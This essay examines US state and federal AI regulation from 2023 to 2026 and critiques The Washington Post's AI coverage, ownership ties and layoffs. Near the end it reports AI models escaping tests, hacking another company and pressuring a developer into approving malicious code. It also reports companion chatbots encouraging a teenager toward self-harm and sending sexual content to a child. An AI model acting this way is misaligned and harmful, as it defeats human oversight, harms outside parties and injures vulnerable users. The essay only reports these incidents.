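Congress had passed no general law on AI, and state legislators were introducing their own bills. BSA, a software trade group, had counted 191 AI bills in 31 states by September 2023, according to Akin Gump's *BSA The Software Alliance Released State AI Legislation Summary* (2023). By February 7, 2024, BSA (2024) had counted 407 in 41 states, 211 of them introduced in January. These totals make regulation look closer than it was, because most bills never become law. When BSA published its first count, states had enacted only 14 AI laws in 2023.

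Most of the state laws dealt with particular uses of AI, such as sexual deepfakes or facial recognition by police. In February 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047, which instead dealt with the most powerful models themselves. According to the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR), Wiener got the idea at "salons" where researchers, entrepreneurs and philosophers discussed AI, and wrote the bill with input from the Center for AI Safety. CJR took the story of the salons from The New York Times. The center had organized the extinction statement of May 2023, and its political arm became one of the bill's three sponsors.

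From the start, the bill applied only to very large models. Akin Gump's *California Introduces Senate Bill 1047* (2024) gives the threshold as 10^26 operations, the same number as in Biden's order, and the cost of training such a model as more than $100 million. In its final form, the bill would have required developers of these models to

- write a safety plan before training and keep the ability to shut down any model still in their control,
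- test whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm," and not release it if the risk was unreasonable,
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the state, and
- leave employees free to report dangers, a protection that two former OpenAI employees turned whistleblowers, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, supported along with the rest of the bill.

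The bill defined critical harm as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The definition also covered harm on that scale from criminal acts carried out by a model largely on its own, and other similarly serious harms. Under the bill, the state attorney general could sue developers.

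### The summer of 2024

The bill passed the state Senate 32 to 1 in May, before the serious lobbying began. Wiener compared the fight between AI safety experts and leading venture capitalists to the Jets and the Sharks of *West Side Story*, and told Fortune (2024) that he "did not appreciate how toxic the division is."

*Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (Local News Matters, 2024) quotes letters opposing the bill from both sides of the divide the Post had described in November. Meta wrote that the bill would deter innovation, and Google wrote that it would make California one of the world's least favorable places to develop AI. Y Combinator and more than 130 start-up founders wrote that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech." OpenAI came out against the bill in August.

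The Post had described Google and OpenAI as eager for regulation, but they joined Tan and Casado in fighting a bill that applied almost entirely to companies like Google and OpenAI. Their opposition seems inconsistent with the idea that big firms wanted safety rules to lock in their lead. A simpler reading is that they liked regulation in general, or regulation they could shape, and disliked being sued. Wiener said the bill turned the companies' voluntary promises into law.

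Anthropic first asked for substantial changes to the bill, and on August 15 Wiener amended it in ways that met many of the company's requests. The new version dropped a planned state agency for frontier models and the penalty of perjury for false safety statements. It also stopped the attorney general from suing over negligent safety practices unless harm had occurred or was imminent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs," though he was not certain. Casado called the amendments "window dressing." Elon Musk, whose company xAI was training its own large models, came out in support of the bill.

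The small-company argument now depended on open-source models. Few start-ups would spend $100 million training a model, but many used Meta's models for free and would suffer if fear of lawsuits led Meta to stop releasing them. This is a better argument than the one Tan made in November, but harder to settle because it depends on what Meta would have done. The amendments eased this concern by limiting the shutdown duty to models a developer still controlled. Lawrence Lessig, a co-founder of Creative Commons, argued that the bill would make open models safer and so more popular.

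Some of Wiener's fellow Democrats opposed the bill. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California, led by Zoe Lofgren, urged Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it. They complained that it neglected present risks such as misinformation and discrimination, according to Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site. AI ethicists had made the same complaint about the pause letter in 2023, but they wanted companies held to account, while the members of Congress were arguing against a bill to regulate them. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed." Context reported that this was apparently the first time she had opposed a state bill from a member of her own party.

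Both sides also claimed public support. Nathan Calvin, of the Center for AI Safety's political arm, said the vast majority of Californians supported the bill. A poll in late August by the AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, found about 70 percent in support. A poll by the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28 percent in support and 46 percent against. The institute asked about safety tests and liability for catastrophes. The chamber told people that small start-ups might have to pay tens of millions in fines for not following the orders of "state bureaucrats," which was misleading because the bill had a $100 million threshold. Neither poll measured what Californians thought of the bill before a pollster described it to them.

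CJR surveyed the dispute in August, drawing on The New York Times, TechCrunch, Platformer and Vox but not on the Post. It named nine individual opponents of the bill and two supporters, Wiener and Geoffrey Hinton. It identified the Center for AI Safety by its ties to effective altruism, and Andreessen Horowitz only as a leading venture capital firm.

CJR gave more space to the bill's text than most, but got an important part of it wrong. It said critical harm included any act by an AI that caused death, injury or property loss and would be a crime if a person did it. The bill counted such acts only if they caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Omitting that condition makes the bill look as reckless as its opponents said, because even a single theft could qualify.

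The best part of CJR's survey covers who should be responsible when someone misuses a model. Sebastian Thrun, who founded Google's self-driving car project, compared AI to a kitchen knife and said that governments should stop people from misusing it, not put an off-switch on it. Kelsey Piper of Vox pointed out that carmakers are liable for defective cars, but the makers of search engines are not liable for what people do with the results. The bill's supporters had to show that a model able to help build a biological weapon is more like a defective car than a search engine.

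Other critics disputed the bill's premise. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, called it "completely hypothetical" science fiction, and Anjney Midha of Andreessen Horowitz thought it highly unlikely that AI would go rogue like Skynet in *The Terminator*. Their objections were relevant because the bill covered crimes that a model committed on its own. But much of its definition of critical harm concerned people using AI to build weapons or attack computer systems, which can happen without AI going rogue.

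### The Assembly vote and the veto

De Vynck and Zakrzewski (2024), in *California AI bill passes State Assembly, pushing AI fight to Newsom*, also presented the risk as one of misuse. They wrote that companies would have to test for "catastrophic" risks, such as a model's ability to teach users to carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons. This was a clear improvement on the Post's talk of sentient machines in the spring of 2023.

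Three of the six sentences in the Benton Institute's summary of the article explain what the bill would do and to whom. The other three cover the vote, Newsom's choice and the fading chance of a federal law, and none discusses how likely a catastrophe is. The Post called the proposed rules the nation's strictest for AI companies, while Wiener called the bill "light touch." Both descriptions could be right, since other states had barely tried to regulate the most powerful models.

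De Vynck and Zakrzewski gave the vote as 41 to 9, as did Ghaffary (2024), in *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing ‘severe harm’*. Wiener's release, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, gave it as 49 to 15, and the official record shows 48 to 16. The 41 to 9 figure was probably an accurate early count. A bill needs 41 votes to pass the 80-seat Assembly, and members may add or change their votes later the same day if the outcome stays the same.

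The bill then returned to the Senate, which approved the amended version and sent it to Newsom. KQED's *California Blinks* described heavy industry lobbying of the governor's office. Newsom told the Los Angeles Times that on a bill like this, a lot depended on "who the last person on the call was." He vetoed the bill on September 29.

The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* covers the political fight over the bill at the expense of its substance. It explains the bill's main duties in two paragraphs and gives each side's argument half a sentence. It refers to "catastrophes" and "catastrophic harms" but gives no example, whereas the Post had named two in August. Yet it mentions the more than 125 entertainers who urged Newsom to sign and an AI-generated rock song from a trade group that wanted a veto. The newspaper did disclose that its editorial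 board had supported the bill.

Outlets also gave different impressions of the dispute through their choice of names. The Los Angeles Times listed Musk among the supporters, but as the chief executive of SpaceX and not as the owner of an AI company, and left out Anthropic and the venture capital firms. Bloomberg Government's *Gavin Newsom Blocks Contentious AI Safety Bill in California* (2024) named OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz as critics. Only Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) made it clear that AI companies disagreed with each other, putting Google, Meta and OpenAI on one side and Anthropic and Musk on the other.

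Newsom said he vetoed the bill because it judged models by their size and not by how people use them. A small, specialized model might be just as dangerous, he wrote, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security." He is right about small models, but that is an argument for a broader law, which would affect the small companies that Tan and Casado had set out to protect. He also objected to strict standards for "even the most basic functions" of a large system. But the developer of a general-purpose model cannot know in advance what people will use it for, so the bill required tests of the model itself.

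Newsom vetoed the bill but remained open to state regulation. He wrote that California could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that a "California-only approach" might well be warranted if Congress did nothing, as Gluck (2024) noted in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*. Lofgren, however, praised the veto in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), saying that the federal government should handle the issue. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill from Wiener, which the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) promoted as the nation's first law on frontier AI safety.

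## 2025: the fight over state laws, campaign money and changes at the paper

In May 2025, a few months before Newsom signed SB 53, the House of Representatives passed President Trump's main tax and spending bill with a clause that barred states from regulating AI for ten years. The clause became known as the moratorium, and it was a form of what lawyers call preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. It would have stopped states from enforcing laws like SB 53. Congress still had no general AI law of its own, so the clause would have removed state rules without replacing them.

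### The moratorium

According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* (2025), supporters argued that a pause on state laws would spare companies from conflicting rules and give Congress time to write one set for the whole country. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce backed the pause, as did two White House technology advisers, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) calls it the top priority of large technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta. In 2023 Microsoft had told Congress that it favored licensing by an independent government body. That position is compatible in principle with support for the pause, but Congress had never created the body.

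The moratorium put many state laws at risk. The Markup (2025) reported that Stanford researchers had counted 131 AI regulations in 43 states since 2016, and that in California alone the moratorium threatened 20 existing laws and 30 proposals. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general objected. So did labor unions, religious groups, conservative commentators and more than 100 consumer and children's advocacy organizations, according to Axios (2025).

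Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, tried to save the clause by weakening it. He and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worked out a version that would last five years and depend on $500 million in federal funds. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said it did nothing to protect children or consumers. According to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, she called it "Section 230 on steroids," a reference to the law that gives online platforms some protection from liability for what their users post. Blackburn then abandoned the compromise and joined Cantwell in sponsoring an amendment to strip the moratorium from the bill.

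The Senate adopted their amendment on July 1 by 99 votes to 1. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted no, according to the policy lawyer Holly Fechner. Cruz's clause had more support than the vote suggests, because Cruz himself voted to remove it once he had lost, and other senators who liked the idea had the same reason to join the winning side. Brett Guthrie, who chaired the House committee responsible, promised to keep working for preemption.

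Fear of runaway AI had little to do with the result. Blackburn worried about children, creative artists and conservative groups, and wanted Congress to pass an online safety law for children before it blocked the states. Her state had outlawed unauthorized AI imitations of musicians' voices. Cantwell mentioned robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, came closest to raising an existential concern when she wrote that "humans are safe for now."

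### A super PAC and a philosophical debate

Eight weeks later, on August 26, The Washington Post's *Super PAC aims to drown out AI critics in US midterms* (2025) reported on Leading the Future, a new super PAC with more than $100 million for the 2026 congressional elections. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on US elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Leading the Future's backers included Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna. It planned to support "pro-AI" candidates and oppose those it thought would slow AI down. Meta was starting its own committee.

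The model was Fairshake, a committee funded by technology and cryptocurrency money. Fairshake led a coalition that put more than $130 million into the 2024 congressional races. The Post credited it with helping to defeat two well-known Democrats, Katie Porter and Sherrod Brown, and friendlier cryptocurrency laws followed.

The Post also said in its opening sentence that the donors wanted "to quash a philosophical debate" about the risk of AI overpowering humanity. The group's own language was blander. In its press release, which Piper (2026) quotes in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, it promised to support candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda." Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs, Collin McCune, said the firm would back politicians who understood the promise of AI. So the phrase looks like the Post's inference. The inference is plausible because a politician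 who has watched a colleague lose to $10 million of advertising may avoid the subject. But a super PAC has no hold over researchers, who were the ones having the philosophical debate. Slashdot's *Pro-AI Group Launches First of Many Attack Ads for US Election* later repeated the phrase as the group's goal, without qualification.

The donors may have had a simpler motive. Fortune (2025) pointed out that OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz had both supported the moratorium, which the Senate had just rejected. A donor who wanted Congress to override state laws would have reason to help elect members willing to do it, whatever the donor thought about extinction.

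The Post described the dispute as one between "doomers" and "AI boomers," who held that AI would help society only if the industry could go ahead without restrictions. It wrote that many of the doomers had ties to effective altruism. De Vynck had drawn roughly the same division in May 2023, with more room for the AI ethicists. Republican governors, unions and child safety groups did much to defeat the moratorium, and few of them were doomers, so the division makes it hard to explain why Silicon Valley lost the Senate vote.

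The article covered money better than the Post's November 2023 report had, because it explained a political donor's connections. It reported that Andreessen Horowitz had endorsed Trump in 2024 and had ties to the White House's AI advisers.

Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had co-sponsored legislation to regulate AI and was running for Congress. Piper wrote that by June 2026 Bores had gained support since the attacks began, and she concluded that the cryptocurrency industry's political strategy does not work for AI. One race is thin evidence for that, but it does suggest that ads against AI regulation can draw attention to it.

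### SB 53 and the December order

After the moratorium failed, California was free to act. SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires developers of the largest models to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state. It leaves out SB 1047's yearly outside audits and its ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, so it mostly requires disclosure. This partly addresses Andrew Strait's complaint, in the Post's GPT-4o article, about how little outsiders can check, because they can at least read the companies' policies.

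By December 2025, Congress had twice declined to override state AI laws, most recently by leaving preemption out of a military spending bill that the House passed on December 10. The next day Trump bypassed Congress by signing an executive order against state regulation. He said companies could forget about building AI in America if they had to get "50 different approvals from 50 different states." States had enacted about 100 AI laws that year, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Trump moves to stop states from passing AI laws*.

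His complaint does not apply to SB 53, which requires companies to provide documents and incident reports but gives the state no power to approve a model. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican congressman from Washington State, had a better argument. He said California's market is so large that its rules become national unless Congress acts, and voters elsewhere have no say in them. But that argument supports a federal law, not an executive order. The order would probably face court challenges, and a federal law would need 60 votes in the Senate, where Republicans held 53 seats.

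The final order exempted state laws on child safety, data centers and governments' own use of AI. The exemption for child safety laws met one of Blackburn's main objections to the moratorium and left states free to act on the subject Tiku had been covering for a year.

### Chatbots and vulnerable users

Tiku's article "AI friendships claim to cure loneliness. Some are ending in suicide" (December 6, 2024) covered companion apps, which let people hold long conversations with an invented character. Tiku told Texas Standard's *Texas parents sue after AI chatbot suggests self-harm to child* (2024) that companies sell these apps sometimes as entertainment and sometimes as a way to ease loneliness. The characters are labeled as chatbots, but Tiku explained in an interview for Chiriguayo and Ta's *Some teens’ relationships with chatbots can spiral toward danger* that their makers design them to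 be agreeable and to reflect what the user writes.

A system built to agree with its users is harmless enough for someone in a good mood, but it may not push back when a teenager who is thinking about self-harm needs it to.

Within days of the article, two Texas families sued Character.AI, one of the largest companion apps. One alleged that the app had introduced a 17-year-old boy to the idea of self-harm, and the other that it had shown an 11-year-old girl sexualized material over two years. A Florida mother had already sued the company, alleging that its chatbot had driven her son to suicide.

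The evidence here differs from anything in the 2023 articles on extinction because families had screenshots, so reporters and courts could read what the software had written to a particular child. The screenshots cannot show how much the messages contributed to a suicide, since suicide usually has several causes and a lonely child may turn to a chatbot because something is already wrong. The wording of Tiku's headline, "ending in suicide", is careful to give only the order of events, though many readers will have taken it to mean that the chatbot caused the death.

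Other Post writers took up the subject in 2025, when the paper also published *Your chatbot friend might be messing with your mind* (The Washington Post, 2025). In December, Caitlin Gibson wrote at length about a girl in Washington State, whom the paper called R, who withdrew from her family after getting an iPhone for her 11th birthday. The version that The Washington Post (2025) supplied to The Philadelphia Inquirer describes a subtle change, with R staying in her room and no longer wanting to go to the pool. Her mother first blamed social media apps. Newser's *She Thought a Predator Was After Her Girl. It Was a Chatbot* (2025) recounts that she then found sexual messages from "Mafia Husband", a chatbot she mistook for an adult predator.

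In these articles, "safety" means product safety, or whether a company has sold something that injures the people who use it. The Post treats parents, their lawyers and child development specialists as the authorities. In 2023 it had mostly used "AI safety" to mean a movement, and had put much of its effort into reporting who funded that movement, a question that didn't arise with parents like R's mother.

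The newer meaning is closer to AI ethics, and closer still to Tiku's own story about Blake Lemoine, where the danger was also that a fluent program would lead someone to treat it as a person. The two meanings overlap if, as Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy had argued, present and catastrophic harms both come from systems that do not behave as intended. Companion apps only partly support his argument, because while no company wanted its chatbot to encourage self-harm, companies did want agreeable characters that people would keep talking to.

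Written testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee in September 2025 cited Tiku's article and argued that companion apps exploit teenagers' need for validation by offering praise without the friction of real friendship.

### The owner, the partner and the opinion pages

The Post has financial ties to two of the companies it covers most. Bezos, who bought the paper for $250 million, is chairman of Amazon, which has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. In April 2025 the Post agreed to let OpenAI's ChatGPT summarize, quote and link to its articles. Four months later it reported on OpenAI's president as a political donor.

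Two articles from the summer of 2026 show how the paper handled these ties. De Vynck, Tiku and Duncan (2026), in *For years, they worried AI might break free*, reported on an OpenAI system that had escaped a test and hacked another company. They disclosed in a parenthesis that the Post has a content partnership with OpenAI. An August 10 article, which ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue*, covered similar failures at several companies and included the same disclosure. It did not mention Amazon's investment in Anthropic, one of the article's two main subjects.

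The stake in Anthropic was more important to disclose than the OpenAI agreement. The agreement benefits the newspaper, but the stake benefits its owner, and most readers would want to know about that first. Despite the omission, the article does not seem to have favored Anthropic. It reported that the company's staff had initially failed to notice its models breaking out, and that British government testers had caught one of them creating online profiles to pressure a software developer into approving malicious code. It also quoted Helen Toner's view that both OpenAI and Anthropic were moving too fast to do things well. Still, readers can allow for a conflict of interest only if they know about it, and two articles are too few to establish the paper's usual practice.

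The opinion section is separate from the newsroom, and Bezos has openly intervened in it. In July 2024, two weeks after the newsroom's article on the GPT-4o tests, the opinion pages ran an essay by Sam Altman arguing that the United States should lead a coalition of democracies in AI so that authoritarian governments would not control it. That October, Bezos stopped the editorial board from endorsing Kamala Harris for president, and more than 250,000 readers canceled their subscriptions within days, according to CJR's *A Dismantling of the Washington Post* (2026).

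In February 2025 Jeff Bezos announced that the opinion section would defend "personal liberties and free markets" every day and leave opposing views to other publishers. Free-market principles would normally count against a law like SB 53, but they don't settle every question about AI. Many defenders of markets accept the old idea that a company should pay for injuries its product causes.

The paper continued to publish that sort of argument. In December 2025, The Washington Post's commentary *‘I’ve seen it all’* (2025) pointed out that many states can prosecute a therapist who leads a patient toward suicide, and raised the question of whether the law might hold language models responsible too. It cited OpenAI's estimate that more than a million users had expressed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT. That estimate measures how many people in distress use the chatbot, not how many it made worse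 or helped.

None of this shows that Bezos shaped the news coverage of AI. One of the harsher critics, a former employee who spoke anonymously to CJR, suggested that he had not, calling the opinion section "the one place that he's putting his imprint on."

### The layoffs of February 2026

On February 4, 2026, the Post laid off more than 300 people. Roush reported that day that Tiku was among them. Korosec and Starr (2026), in *The Washington Post is retreating from Silicon Valley when it matters most*, reported that the technology desk lost 14 people, as many technology journalists as the paper employed before its 2018 expansion. The larger group that covered technology, science, health and business shrank from 80 to 33, according to Drew Harwell, a Post technology reporter. Korosec and Starr described the San Francisco bureau as a shell.

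The paper also dismissed Caroline O'Donovan, who covered Amazon, and the reporter who covered Blue Origin, Bezos's rocket company. Less than 48 hours earlier, Bezos had been showing the secretary of defense around Blue Origin's buildings in Florida. The dismissals have the same effect on coverage of Bezos's companies whatever the motive, but the Post's finances are enough to explain them without supposing that he was getting rid of people who wrote about him. The paper had reportedly lost $100 million in 2024, and its daily visits had fallen from 22.5 million in January 2021 to about 3 million by the middle of 2024. It also made cuts unrelated to his companies, closing its sports and books sections and letting go all its correspondents in the Middle East.

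Matt Murray, the executive editor, told the staff that politics and government would remain the largest part of the news operation. If they do, the Post will be better placed to cover fights over AI safety laws than safety problems inside AI companies, where sources take years to cultivate and mostly live in California.

The cuts were deeper than management first acknowledged. CJR's *The Washington Post Gave Up on Diverse Coverage Well Before Layoffs* (2026) reported that they reached nearly half the newsroom. Then so many remaining staff resigned that editors began asking people to come back. CJR's *The Post Tries to Regroup* (2026) reported that the paper had offered 15 newsroom union members a "delayed layoff," under which they would work through July and collect severance later. Tiku appeared to be among those who returned.

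De Vynck was still at the paper that July, when he, Tiku and Ian Duncan wrote about the OpenAI escape. They opened with the parable of an AI that turns people into paper clips, and quoted Christian Catalini, a research scientist at MIT, who said the worry was less a model "turning evil" than one that follows its instructions in ways nobody expected. The Post's GPT-4o story had relied on insiders, but for this one the reporters had to work largely from blog posts by OpenAI and Hugging Face, the company hacked in the escape, because both declined to share more.
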